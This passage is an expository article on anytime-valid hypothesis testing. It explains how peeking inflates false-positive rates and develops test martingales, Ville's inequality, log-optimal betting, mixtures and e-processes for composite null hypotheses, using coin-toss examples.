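# Anytime-valid tests with e-processes and test martingales: what their error guarantee covers and what it does not

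## Repeated looks at data, and the basic terms

Anytime-valid testing is a family of statistical methods that let researchers check the evidence as often as they like while data come in, and stop whenever they like, without raising the risk of a false alarm above a limit chosen beforehand. Its central tool is the e-process, a running score of the evidence against a hypothesis. These methods address a weakness of ordinary significance tests. A researcher might compute a p-value, find it a little above 0.05, and then keep collecting data and recomputing it until it falls below 0.05. Statisticians call this peeking, or optional stopping. When there is no effect, it produces a "significant" result much more often than the 5% of the time that the threshold suggests.

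### A test with a fixed number of tosses

Suppose someone tosses a coin to find out whether it is fair. The null hypothesis is the hypothesis being tested, here that the coin is fair. A null hypothesis is simple if it consists of one probability distribution. "The tosses are independent and each lands heads with probability 1/2" is simple, because it fixes the probability of every possible sequence of heads and tails. "The tosses are independent and the probability of heads is at most 1/2" is composite, because it is a set of distributions, one for each probability of heads from 0 to 1/2.

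The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and the plan is to toss it 20 times. If 15 tosses land heads, the p-value is 0.041, because a fair coin gives a split of 15 to 5 or worse, in either direction, about 4.1% of the time. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, and alpha is the limit that the researcher sets on its probability, usually 0.05. The rule "reject if the p-value is at most alpha" keeps the probability within that limit, but only under the sampling plan that the researcher used to compute the p-value. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) puts this condition at the centre of its review of a decade of statistical reform. With 20 tosses and no earlier look, the rule rejects when either side comes up at least 15 times, so its type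 I error probability is 4.1%.

Now the researcher also checks the data after 10 tosses. A split of 9 to 1 or worse has a p-value of at most 0.021, so the researcher stops and rejects if one occurs. Otherwise the tossing continues to 20. The combined procedure rejects a fair coin with probability 5.4%, which exceeds the 5% limit that each test meets on its own. This is less than the sum of the two tests' error rates, because a lopsided first half makes a lopsided total more likely, but the extra look still adds to the risk of a false rejection.

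### How the error rate grows

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) tabulates this growth for a trial of two equally good treatments, with a test at the 5% level after each equal batch of patients. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) reprints figures that Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 for matched pairs of subjects. Each pair favours one treatment or the other, like a coin toss, and the researcher tests after every pair.

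| Number of looks | Chance of a false rejection, normally distributed outcomes (Pocock) | Chance of a false rejection, coin-like outcomes (Ludbrook) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | – |
| 2 | 8% | – |
| 5 | 14% | – |
| 10 | 19% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 25% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 53% | – |
| no limit | 100% | – |

The coin-like figures are lower because the p-value of a count moves in jumps. Even five heads in five tosses give a p-value of 0.0625, so none of the first five looks can reject a fair coin, and most later looks reject one less than 5% of the time. The figures for normal outcomes are easy to reproduce. Patra and Jha simulated 20,000 two-group studies with no true effect, looking after every 10 pupils per group up to 1,000. By the tenth look, 19.5% of the studies had produced a p-value below 0.05, and by the hundredth, 37.6% had. Klim McPherson explained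 the problem plainly to clinicians in 1974, in a two-page note in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. His example also had ten looks and a false-positive rate of nearly 20%, as Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

With no limit on the number of looks, a false rejection becomes certain. Robbins (1952) explained why in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*. Let S_n be the sum of n independent observations that, under the null hypothesis, are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The standard one-sided test rejects when S_n is greater than a√n, where the constant a sets the error rate; a = 3.09 gives one false rejection in a thousand for a single look. The test works at a fixed n because the typical size of S_n is √n. But the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far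 such sums stray over time, implies that S_n repeatedly comes close to √(2n log log n). The factor log log n grows very slowly but without bound, so S_n eventually exceeds a√n for any a, though this takes longer when a is larger.

A rougher argument also shows that repeated testing will eventually produce a false positive. Suppose a researcher looks only after 100 observations, then after 10,000, then after a million, and so on. At each new look 99% of the data are new, so the result depends very little on the previous one, and the test has an almost fresh 5% chance of a false positive. If the looks continue forever, one of them is certain to produce one. This takes a long time because each fresh chance requires a hundred times as much data as the one before. Even a thousand equally spaced looks raise the error rate only to 53%. In studies of ordinary length, the worry is therefore that a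 nominal 5% test has an actual error rate of 15% or 30%.

### Who peeks, and why

Robbins imagined an unscrupulous experimenter who sets out to fool an unwary statistician, and remarked that "the two are often the same person". The study of "power poses" is an example. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that confident postures raise testosterone and lower cortisol. Other researchers failed to replicate the result, and in 2016 Carney posted a letter disowning it, as Quartz recounts. *Power pose co-author*, on Decision Science News, reproduces the letter in full. In it, Carney writes that the team ran about 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5, and checked the effect on risk-taking along the way, which at the time "seemed like saving money".

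Four equally spaced looks raise the false positive rate of a 5% test to 13%, by Pocock's calculation. The rate here was probably a little lower, because the later batches were small and added little new information. In the letter, the team also admits to reporting the smaller of two p-values (0.05 instead of 0.052) and selecting the self-report questions that "worked". The case shows that competent researchers can peek in good faith, but nobody can say how much of the false result came from peeking.

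Surveys suggest that researchers often check whether their results are significant before deciding whether to collect more data. For *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices*, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) contacted 5,964 academic psychologists in the United States, and 2,155 responded. In the control group, 56% admitted to the practice, as did 58% of a second group whose honesty determined the size of a donation to charity. Those who admitted it mostly saw nothing wrong with it, rating it 1.79 on average on a scale where 2 means defensible. Agnoli and colleagues (2017) repeated the survey among Italian psychologists and found similar admission rates for the listed practices. In *Questionable research practices in ecology and evolution*, 42% of respondents said they had collected more data after checking for significance.

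These percentages are the share of people who have ever done it, not the share of studies in which it happened. In a smaller survey that asked 133 conference attendees about 25 practices, John and colleagues found that 64% of the admissions were to doing something "once or twice". The 36% response rate could also have biased the percentages in either direction, although John and colleagues thought that people would under-report if anything.

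Researchers sometimes have good reason to look at the data early. In a cancer trial, it would be unethical to wait for the last patient before checking whether one treatment is killing people. Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 ran analyses while the trial was in progress, but of the 38 for which he got an answer about stopping rules, 22 had none. He proposed using a stricter p-value threshold at each look. To keep the overall false positive rate at 5%, the threshold must be about 0.0106 for each of ten looks, or 0.0158 for each of five. In a lymphoma trial he used as an illustration, the p-value at the fifth and last look was below 0.05 but above 0.0158, so the investigators could not declare a difference under this scheme, although they could have with an unadjusted threshold of 0.05.

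This works, and trials still use such designs. The one restriction is that investigators must fix the number of looks in advance. The designs therefore don't help a psychologist who planned to stop at 25 subjects and then found the money for ten more, or a company that watches an online experiment all day. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* that researchers need tools that fully accommodate peeking, because statisticians have warned against it since the 1940s with little effect on practice.

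### What a stopping rule may use

Such tools require an exact definition of which stopping decisions they allow. That definition starts with the filtration, the record of what information is available at each time. For someone who watches every toss of a coin, the filtration contains nothing before the first toss, the first result after one toss, the first two results after two, and so on. A filtration never shrinks over time, but it can omit some of the data. An observer who learns only whether each toss matched the previous one has a coarser filtration, and statisticians sometimes discard information on purpose.

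A stopping time is a rule for when to stop that uses only the information available so far. Formally, at every time t, the information in the filtration must determine whether the rule has already called for a stop. "Stop after two heads in a row" is a stopping time because the tosses so far show whether this has happened. "Stop just before the next tail" is not a stopping time, because following it requires knowing how the next toss will land. This restriction matters in betting because a gambler who bets on heads and could always leave just before the next tail would never lose.

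A researcher who stops when the p-value falls below 0.05 is using a valid stopping time, because the p-value depends only on the data so far. But the p-value's guarantee holds only for a sample size fixed in advance. The solution is to replace the p-value with a measure of evidence whose guarantee holds for every stopping time.

### Fair bets and martingales

That measure comes from gambling. A bettor starts with 1 unit of money and before each toss may stake any part of what they have, at the odds that the null hypothesis implies. If the null hypothesis is that the coin is fair, every unit staked on heads returns 2 units after heads and nothing after tails. Staking half the money on the first toss leaves the bettor with 1.5 or 0.5 units, which averages 1 if the coin is fair. The bettor may use the results so far to change the stake, switch to tails, skip a toss or stop. If the coin is fair,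 no way of betting or choosing when to stop can raise the bettor's expected wealth above 1.

Contrary to casino folklore, doubling the stake after each loss does not raise a bettor's expected wealth in a fair game. Suppose a bettor starts with one unit, stakes 1/7 of it on heads, doubles the stake after each loss, and leaves at the first head. Three tails in a row lose the whole unit, since 1/7 + 2/7 + 4/7 = 1. The bettor therefore leaves with 8/7 seven times in eight and with nothing one time in eight, so the expected wealth is 7/8 × 8/7 = 1, the same as at the start. The scheme combines a high chance of a small gain with a small chance of ruin. A gambler with unlimited credit and time could keep doubling and be sure of a profit, which is why the theory requires that wealth never fall below zero.

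A martingale is a process whose expected next value, given the record so far, equals its present value. If M_t is the value at time t and F_t is the record up to that time, the condition is E[M_t | F_{t−1}] = M_{t−1}. The bettor's wealth is a martingale if the coin is fair. In a supermartingale the expected next value may also be lower than the present one, so the condition has "≤" in place of "=". Both properties depend on the assumed probabilities. The earlier bettor stakes half the wealth on heads at even odds. If heads has probability 0.4, the expected wealth after the toss is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9 of the present wealth. Under the composite null hypothesis that heads has probability at most 1/2, this bettor's wealth is a supermartingale for every probability in the set. If heads has probability 0.6, the same sum gives 1.1, so the expected wealth grows with every toss. The wealth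 itself still tends to shrink, because half is too large a stake for such a slight bias. Six heads and four tails, the typical result of ten tosses, turn 1 unit into 0.71. With a stake of one fifth, the same ten tosses turn 1 unit into 1.22, and in the long run the wealth grows without limit.

Growing wealth is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis, and it remains valid however often the data are checked. When the null hypothesis is true, repeated checks will eventually find a p-value below 0.05, but the probability that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, as the next section proves. In Patra and Jha's simulation, with a hundred looks at the data, a score of this kind reached 20 in 2.2% of the studies without an effect, while the p-value gave a false positive in 37.6%.

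### Where the method comes from

Ramdas and colleagues trace testing a hypothesis by betting against it at least to the French mathematician Jean Ville, in 1939. Statisticians arrived at sequential methods separately. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald, at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, developed a test that follows the ratio between the probability of the data under an alternative and their probability under the null hypothesis, and stops when the ratio leaves a fixed interval. The test reduced the number of samples needed to inspect munitions, and according to Ludbrook the authorities kept it classified for that reason. Wald described it in a restricted report in 1943 and published a paper on it in 1945. Lai (2009), in *Martingales in Sequential Analysis and Time Series, 1945–1985*, notes that Wald built the theory from scratch, without martingales, and that Joseph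 Doob then noticed its martingale structure and set it out in a 1953 book. In the 1960s Robbins, who had earlier posed the problem of optional stopping, worked on it with Donald Darling. They and their successors introduced confidence sequences, which are sequences of intervals that, with a stated probability, contain the true value at every time simultaneously. They also introduced tests that are certain to reject a false null hypothesis eventually.

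For half a century this remained a niche. Ramdas and colleagues date the change to 2017, when several general proposals for composite null hypotheses appeared "almost out of the blue". The vocabulary settled in papers that circulated from 2019 on. Vladimir Vovk and Ruodu Wang, and Peter Grünwald, Rianne de Heide and Wouter Koolen, used the term e-value for a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis. The "e" stands for both expectation and evidence. Glenn Shafer called much the same statistic a betting score. Larry Wasserman, Aaditya Ramdas and Sivaraman Balakrishnan published universal inference, a method that yields an e-process for a composite null hypothesis whenever one can write down likelihoods.

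## Testing one probability distribution by betting against it

When the null hypothesis is a single probability distribution P, the fair price of a bet is its expected payoff under P. Anyone who doubts P can buy bets at these prices and try to make a profit.

### The e-value and the test martingale

For a simple null hypothesis P, a nonnegative statistic S is an e-value if E_P[S] ≤ 1, where E_P is the expectation under P. The observed value of S is also called an e-value. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2020) describes S as a ticket that costs 1 dollar and pays S dollars once the data are in. If P is true, buyers cannot expect to gain, so a ticket that pays 20 dollars suggests that something is wrong with P. The buyer must choose the ticket before seeing the outcome. The tester bets "merely to make a point" (Shafer, 2019, *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical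 and Scientific Communication*), so the stakes can be tiny or imaginary.

Take the fair coin as the null hypothesis, and a bettor who suspects that heads has probability 0.6. At every toss this bettor stakes a fifth of their wealth on heads, so heads multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and tails by 0.8. With a fair coin the factor averages (1.2 + 0.8)/2 = 1, which makes it an e-value. The wealth M_t after t tosses is the product of the factors so far:

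M_t = 1.2^(number of heads) × 0.8^(number of tails)

After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the wealth is about 7.5.

This wealth is a test martingale, which is a martingale under the null hypothesis that starts at 1 and never falls below zero. If the bettor sometimes discards money, the wealth is a test supermartingale instead. The guarantee below holds for both.

Multiplying the factors matters when a researcher chooses when to stop. Suppose a researcher reports only the latest toss, with a score of 2 for heads and 0 for tails. Each score is an e-value because it averages 1 if the coin is fair, but a researcher who stops at the first head always reports a 2. For this reason, Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) warn in *E-values as statistical evidence* that a sequence of e-values is not automatically safe to stop at a moment of one's choosing. The running product is safe, provided that each factor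 has an expected value of at most 1 given everything that came before. In this example, a single tail reduces the product to 0 permanently, so someone who waits for the first head ends with 2 if the first toss lands heads and 0 otherwise, which averages 1 if the coin is fair.

Multiplication also lets different research groups contribute to one score. If one group multiplies its money by 3 and a second group then runs a new trial and multiplies its own by 4, the combined score is 12. The second group may look at the first result before it designs its bet or decides whether to run a trial at all.

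### Every bet is a likelihood ratio

The factors 1.2 and 0.8 are the ratios 0.6/0.5 and 0.4/0.5. Each one compares the probability of the outcome under the bettor's alternative with its probability under the null hypothesis. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio, and any likelihood ratio with P in the denominator is an e-value. Write p(x) and q(x) for the probabilities that P and an alternative Q give to the outcome x, and suppose that p(x) is never zero. Then

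E_P[q/p] = Σ p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) = 1.

The probabilities p(x) cancel, and the probabilities q(x) add up to 1. For continuous data, integrals and densities replace the sums and probabilities.

Conversely, every unit bet against P is a likelihood ratio. A unit bet is a nonnegative payoff S whose expected value under P is 1. Define q(x) = S(x)p(x). These numbers are nonnegative and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution Q, and S = q/p. Shafer calls Q the alternative that the bet implies. Staking a fraction s of one's wealth on heads implies a heads probability of (1 + s)/2. A stake of one fifth implies 0.6, and the stake of one half that proved too large in the earlier example implies 0.75.

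The argument extends to a sequence of observations. The wealth after t observations is q(x_1, …, x_t)/p(x_1, …, x_t), a product of one ratio per observation, each conditional on the past. Since the null hypothesis fixes the denominator, Dixit and Martin (2024) conclude in *Anytime valid and asymptotically efficient inference driven by predictive recursion* that constructing a test martingale comes down to choosing Q. The bettor does not have to specify all of Q beforehand, only a distribution for the next observation before each bet.

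The bettor does not have to believe in Q either. Chugg and colleagues give an example from data compression. Under the null hypothesis that a string of n bits comes from fair coin flips, every string has probability 2^(−n). A program such as zip encodes the string in L bits. By Kraft's inequality, the numbers 2^(−L) sum to at most 1 over all possible strings, so they can serve as the probabilities q, and the e-value is 2^(n−L). Saving 10 bits multiplies the bettor's money by 1,024. In 2005 Ryabko and Monarev showed that such programs can substantially compress the output of standard random number generators. That is strong evidence against fair coin flips, but it is not evidence that zip describes how the generators work.

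An ordinary significance test is also a bet, but an all-or-nothing one. With 100 tosses, a one-sided 5% test rejects the fair coin at 59 heads or more, which has probability 4.4% if the coin is fair. The equivalent bet costs 1 unit and pays 1/0.0443 = 22.6 units if at least 59 tosses land heads, and nothing otherwise. At 60 heads it pays three times as much as the bet on 0.6, but at 58 heads it leaves nothing to bet with, while the bet on 0.6 still leaves 3.3 units.

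### The proof of Ville's inequality

If the coin is fair, the bettor's wealth is unlikely ever to become large. The proof has four steps.

**Expected wealth at a stopping time is at most 1.** Let τ be a stopping time, and let n be a horizon, a number of tosses after which the bettor stops in any case. To stop is the same as to stake nothing from then on. Whether the bettor is still playing at toss t depends only on the first t − 1 results, so this is settled before toss t lands. Toss t then changes the expected wealth by zero, whether the bettor plays it or not. Adding up the changes over n tosses gives

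E_P[M_min(τ, n)] = 1.

If a stopping rule has no horizon, letting n grow gives E_P[M_τ] ≤ 1 by Fatou's lemma, a standard result about limits of nonnegative quantities. The lemma applies because wealth never falls below zero. The expected wealth can be lower than 1. For example, the bettor on 0.6 might quit only when their wealth has fallen to one half or less. With a fair coin, the logarithm of the wealth falls by 0.020 per toss on average, so the wealth is certain to fall that far eventually, and the bettor always leaves with at most half a unit.

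The bettor stops when the wealth first reaches or exceeds 1/alpha, which is 20 units for an alpha of 0.05. If this happens within n tosses, M_min(τ, n) is at least 1/alpha; otherwise, the wealth is still below 1/alpha after n tosses.

**Markov's inequality** states that P(X ≥ c) ≤ E_P[X]/c for any nonnegative X and positive c. For example, if X averages 1, it is 20 or more with probability at most 1/20, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1. Setting X = M_min(τ, n) and c = 1/alpha shows that the wealth reaches 1/alpha within n tosses with probability at most alpha.

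**Let the horizon grow.** With a longer horizon the wealth has more chances to reach 1/alpha, so the probability rises with n. But it never exceeds alpha for any n, so its limit, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/alpha, does not exceed alpha either:

P(M_t ≥ 1/alpha for some t) ≤ alpha.

This is Ville's inequality, which covers every look at once with the same threshold. Markov's inequality alone gives this bound only for one look at a time chosen in advance. Ramdas and colleagues recount that Ville called his result the theorem of gamblers' ruin. A gambler who starts with 1 unit has little chance of ever winning the casino's whole capital of 1/alpha units.

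In the coin example, the bound is close to the true error rate. When the wealth first reaches 20, it is between 20 and 24, because it was below 20 before the last toss and a head multiplies it by only 1.2. The wealth is also the probability of the tosses so far if heads has probability 0.6, divided by their probability under a fair coin. Each sequence of tosses that ends when the wealth first reaches 20 is therefore between 1/24 and 1/20 as probable under a fair coin as under 0.6. If heads has probability 0.6, the wealth is certain to reach 20 eventually, so the probabilities of these sequences under 0.6 add up to 1. A fair coin therefore produces a false rejection with probability between 4.2% and 5%, and the rate is below 5% only because the wealth can overshoot 20.

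Because the bound covers every stopping time, the analyst does not need to know which one the data collector used. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, imagine a scientist who receives a record of eight tosses, seven heads and one tail in the third place, but is not told how the collector decided to stop. If the plan was to toss eight times, the one-sided p-value is 0.035. If the plan was to stop after five heads in a row, it is 0.078. The bettor on 0.6 has 1.2^7 × 0.8 = 2.9 units under either plan, or with no plan. But the record must be complete. If the collector left out some early tails, no calculation on the remaining tosses can correct for the omission.

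Testing by betting also covers every other test with this kind of guarantee, so the remaining choice is which bet to make. Ramdas and Wang start with any procedure that monitors the data and has a probability of at most alpha of ever falsely rejecting P. They turn it into a score that is 0 until the procedure rejects and 1/alpha from then on. If P is true, the expected score at any stopping time is at most alpha × 1/alpha = 1. Rejecting when the score reaches 1/alpha reproduces the original procedure exactly.

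### The anytime-valid p-value

Ville's inequality also yields a p-value that researchers can recompute after every observation. It is 1 divided by the highest wealth so far:

p_t = 1/max(M_0, M_1, …, M_t).

Under the null hypothesis, the probability that p_t ever falls to u or below is at most u, because p_t can fall that low only if the bettor's wealth reaches 1/u. Researchers can therefore stop at any time and report the current p_t. p_t never rises, so if the wealth peaks at 12 units and then falls to 5, p_t stays at 1/12, or about 0.083.

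If the wealth is at its highest so far, 7.5, after 60 heads in 100 tosses, p_t is 1/7.5 = 0.13. The ordinary one-sided p-value for the same data is 0.028, the probability that a fair coin gives at least 60 heads in exactly 100 tosses. p_t is larger partly because it remains valid no matter when the tossing stops.

To convert an ordinary p-value into a betting score, one has to shrink its reciprocal, 1/p. For 60 heads, 1/p is about 35. A ticket that wins if at least 60 tosses land heads would pay this amount, but only someone who already knew the result would have chosen 60 as the cut-off. Shafer calls this cheating, and notes that if p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the null hypothesis, 1/p has an infinite expected value. Shafer instead uses 1/√p − 1, a rule whose only justification is that it is easy to remember. It turns a p-value of 0.028 into a score of 4.9.

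The highest wealth so far similarly overstates the evidence. After one toss, the bettor on 0.6 has 1.2 or 0.8, so the highest wealth so far, counting the starting 1, is 1.2 or 1. With a fair coin this averages 1.1, but an e-value can average at most 1. Ramdas and Wang compare using the unadjusted maximum to judging a company by the most it was ever worth. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2009) works out which functions, now called adjusters, shrink the maximum enough to make it a valid e-value.

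### Why the bettor maximises the expected logarithm

Any choice of Q keeps the error rate below alpha. What depends on Q is how fast the wealth grows when the null hypothesis is false. Suppose heads really has probability 0.6. The logarithm of the wealth then grows on average by

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = 0.020 per toss.

This is the growth rate. For the wealth to reach 20 units, its logarithm must reach ln 20 = 3.0, which takes about 149 tosses at this rate. The exact average is a little higher, though less than 158, because the last head usually takes the wealth a little past 20. After 149 tosses the logarithm of the wealth has a standard deviation of 2.4, so a single run could easily leave the bettor with 2 units or with 200.

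The logarithm matters because each toss multiplies the wealth by a factor. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and by the law of large numbers, the average of many of these logarithms settles near its expected value. After many tosses, the wealth is therefore roughly e^(growth rate × number of tosses), so the constant bet with the highest expected logarithm beats every other constant bet in the long run. John Kelly made this point about gambling in 1956.

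The bet that achieves this maximum is the likelihood ratio with the true alternative in the numerator. To see why, let Q be true and compare the bet q/p with any other unit bet, which has the form r/p for some distribution R. The shortfall of the other bet is

E_Q[ln(q/p)] − E_Q[ln(r/p)] = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/r(x)).

The null probabilities have cancelled. For every positive number y, ln y ≤ y − 1. Applying this to y = r(x)/q(x) gives

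Σ q(x) ln(r(x)/q(x)) ≤ Σ q(x) (r(x)/q(x) − 1) = Σ r(x) − Σ q(x) ≤ 0.

The shortfall is the negative of the sum on the left, so it is never negative and is zero only if R equals Q, a result known as Gibbs's inequality. The best possible growth rate, E_Q[ln(q/p)], is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, it equals the 0.020 above. Ramdas and Wang prove that the likelihood ratio also has the highest expected logarithm at every stopping time that is certain to arrive when Q is true, so the bettor does not need a different bet for each stopping rule.

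Shafer uses the same quantity to judge a study before it starts. The implied target of a bet is e raised to its expected logarithm under the implied alternative. For 100 tosses and a bet on a heads probability of 0.6, the target is e^(2.01) = 7.5, which is also the factor by which the bet multiplies the stake if 60 tosses land heads. A researcher who hopes to multiply the stake by 20 can therefore see that 100 tosses are probably too few.

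Maximising the expected logarithm is one possible aim, and other aims lead to other bets. A researcher who will make one decision after exactly 100 tosses, and cares only about the chance of rejecting, does best with the all-or-nothing ticket, even though its expected logarithm is minus infinity because it can pay nothing. The expected logarithm can also be a poor guide to a single bet. Ramdas and Wang construct an e-value that exceeds 100 with a probability above 99% when the alternative is true, yet has an expected logarithm of minus infinity because it is occasionally extremely close to zero. This bet would suit someone who could place only one, but would ruin anyone who kept repeating it. Ramdas and colleagues point out that, for independent observations from one distribution, maximising the expected logarithm also comes close to minimising the average time to reach 1/alpha when alpha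 is small, so it suits a researcher who intends to continue until the evidence is strong.

### Betting too much

A bettor who exaggerates the bias of the coin can lose everything although the null hypothesis is false. Suppose heads has probability 0.6 but the bettor bets on 0.8, which means staking three fifths of their wealth on heads each time. The factors are now 1.6 and 0.4, and the growth rate is

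0.6 × ln 1.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.085 per toss.

The wealth falls to zero by the law of large numbers. The typical result of 100 tosses, 60 heads, leaves the bettor with 0.0002 units. The bettor is right that the coin favours heads, but the coin is closer to fair than to the bias they are betting on.

The expected wealth does not show this. It grows by a factor of 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.12 per toss, to more than 80,000 units after 100 tosses, because of rare runs with very many heads. The bettor needs at least 67 heads in 100 tosses to avoid a loss, and gets them about 9% of the time. Maximising expected wealth would be even worse, because it requires staking everything on heads at every toss, which Ramdas and colleagues call "betting the farm". The first tail would reduce the wealth to zero, where it would stay however strong the later evidence, and the chance of surviving ten tosses is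 only 0.6^10, or 0.6%.

| Heads probability the bettor bets on | Share of wealth staked on heads | Growth rate per toss if 0.6 is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10% | 0.015 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 0.020 |
| 0.7 | 40% | −0.002 |
| 0.8 | 60% | −0.085 |

Betting too little is a smaller mistake than betting too much. Half the ideal stake still gives three quarters of the best growth rate, while double the ideal stake loses money. Some investors who follow Kelly's rule stake only half, or another fraction, of what it recommends because they are unsure of their probabilities.

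### When the alternative is unknown

A researcher seldom knows how biased the coin would be if it were biased, but can still fix an alternative, such as the smallest bias that would matter in practice. This works well if the true bias is near the chosen value or more extreme in the same direction, although the growth is then slower than it could be. It fails if the bias goes the other way.

Another answer is to spread the money. The bettor splits the starting unit into many accounts, one for each heads probability θ, and each account bets on its own θ throughout. Every account is a test martingale, so the total is one as well. This is the method of mixtures. If the bettor spreads the money evenly over all values of θ from 0 to 1, the total after k heads in n tosses is

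M_n = 2^n × ∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) dθ,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. For 60 heads in 100 tosses this is about 0.91. The bettor has lost a little money on data with a one-sided p-value of 0.028, because half of the accounts bet on tails and many of the others bet on far too strong a bias. Spreading the money only over values from 0.5 to 1 would have given 1.8.

| Heads in 100 tosses | Wealth, bet on 0.6 | Wealth, bet on 0.8 | Wealth, money spread evenly over 0 to 1 |
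|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | less than 0.000001 | less than 0.000001 | 23 million |
| 40 | 0.002 | less than 0.000001 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.13 | less than 0.000001 | 0.12 |
| 60 | 7.5 | 0.0002 | 0.91 |
| 70 | 432 | 224 | 427 |
| 80 | 25,000 | 235 million | 23 million |

The spread bet beats the others by a wide margin only in rows where the coin favours tails, but it never loses nearly all its wealth when the coin is clearly biased. Its handicap also matters less as data accumulate. At 60 heads in 100, it has an eighth of the wealth of the bet on 0.6. At 600 heads in 1,000, it has about a twenty-sixth, but that is still 22 million units, compared with 560 million. In the long run, the logarithms of the two bets' wealth grow at the same rate.

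The bettor can also use the plug-in method, which means estimating the heads probability before each toss and betting on that estimate. Any estimate is allowed if it uses only past data. But a bettor who uses the share of heads so far can lose everything. If the first toss lands heads, the estimate is 1, so the bettor stakes everything on heads and loses it all at the first tail. Ramdas and colleagues recommend smoothing the estimate slightly, for example by adding an imaginary head and an imaginary tail, which gives (k + 1)/(t + 2) after k heads in t tosses. For a coin, this rule produces exactly the same wealth as the even spread over 0 to 1. This is because the accounts whose θ fits the tosses better come to hold more of the money, and the average θ, weighted by the money in each account, is also (k + 1)/(t + 2).

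The restriction to past data is essential. An analyst who sees 60 heads in 100 tosses, picks 0.6 because it fits best, and reports the likelihood ratio of 7.5 does not have an e-value, even though the bettor who chose 0.6 beforehand has the same number. After a single toss, the best-fitting heads probability is 1 or 0, and the ratio is 2 whichever way the coin lands, so its expected value is 2. For 100 tosses of a fair coin, the expected value is about 13. Dixit and Martin point out more generally that likelihood ratios with a maximised numerator are not e-values.

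Ramdas and Wang compare the methods in a simulation. The observations are normal with variance 1, the null hypothesis puts their mean at 0, and the true mean is 0.3. A bettor who knows the true mean has a growth rate of 0.045 per observation, against 0.025 for one who bets on a mean of 0.1 throughout. In 1,000 runs of 500 observations each, the wealth from two plug-in bets and a mixture falls behind the fully informed bettor's early on, when there are few observations to learn from, and then grows at nearly the same rate. All three methods end well ahead of the bet on 0.1.

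How to spread the money is a matter of judgement. A researcher with reason to expect a small bias can bet more of it on small biases. Otherwise, the researcher can look for the spread that does best in the worst case, as Grünwald and colleagues propose. A poor choice makes the money grow more slowly but cannot raise the error rate.

The mixture divides the money over values of θ in the same form as a Bayesian prior distribution, which expresses beliefs about θ before the data arrive. The wealth equals the Bayes factor, the number by which the data multiply the odds of the alternative hypothesis against the null. The bettor does not have to hold those beliefs, since the weights only record how the money was divided. Vovk (2020), in *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"*, notes that betting scores and Bayes factors essentially coincide when the null hypothesis is simple, but are different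 notions when it is composite. A Bayes factor then averages over the distributions in the null hypothesis, whereas an e-value has to be a fair or unfavourable bet under each of them.

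## Testing a set of distributions with e-processes

Few research hypotheses fix the probability of every possible result. For example, "the new drug cures no more patients than the old one" does not specify either cure rate, and "the average effect is zero" does not specify how much individual measurements vary. Such null hypotheses are called composite because each includes a set of distributions. The researcher does not know which distribution in the set might be true, so a test must keep the probability of a false rejection at or below alpha under every one of them.

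Sometimes a single bet is valid for the whole set. For example, the bet on a heads probability of 0.6 is valid when the null hypothesis is that heads has probability at most 1/2. The same bet fails when the null hypothesis is that the tosses are independent and come from some coin, fair or biased, because that set includes a coin with heads probability 0.7. With that coin, the logarithm of the bettor's wealth grows by 0.06 per toss on average, so the wealth is certain to pass 20 eventually even though the null hypothesis is true.

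### Two definitions of the e-process

A nonnegative process S_t, calculated from the record up to time t, is an e-process for a null hypothesis if

E_P[S_τ] ≤ 1 for every stopping time τ and every distribution P in the null hypothesis.

In other words, S is an e-value whenever anyone stops, whichever member of the null hypothesis is true.

An equivalent definition uses parallel bets. A bettor has a separate account for each P in the null hypothesis, starts it with 1 unit, and uses it to bet against P at the odds P implies. All the bets are on the same outcomes, but they may differ between accounts. A nonnegative process is an e-process if it never exceeds the wealth in any account. Formally, for each P there is a test martingale M_t^P such that, with probability 1 under P, S_t ≤ M_t^P at every time t. The lowest wealth across the accounts at each time is therefore an e-process. Ramdas and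 Wang treat the accounts only as an interpretation, since nobody could run infinitely many.

The definition by accounts implies the definition by stopping times. If P is true, the expected wealth of P's account at any stopping time is at most 1, and S never exceeds that wealth. Ville's inequality also holds for S, because S can reach 1/alpha only if P's account does, which has probability at most alpha.

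To prove the converse for a fixed P, let V_t be the highest expected value of S that someone who has seen the record up to time t could obtain by choosing when to stop. This process V is called the Snell envelope of S. V_t is at least S_t, because stopping at once is an option, and V_0 is at most 1 by assumption. V is also a supermartingale, because having to wait for another observation can only remove options. Adding back the average amount by which V falls at each step gives a martingale that is at least as high as V. This martingale is the wealth of P's account.

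### When a sequence of e-values is safe to stop

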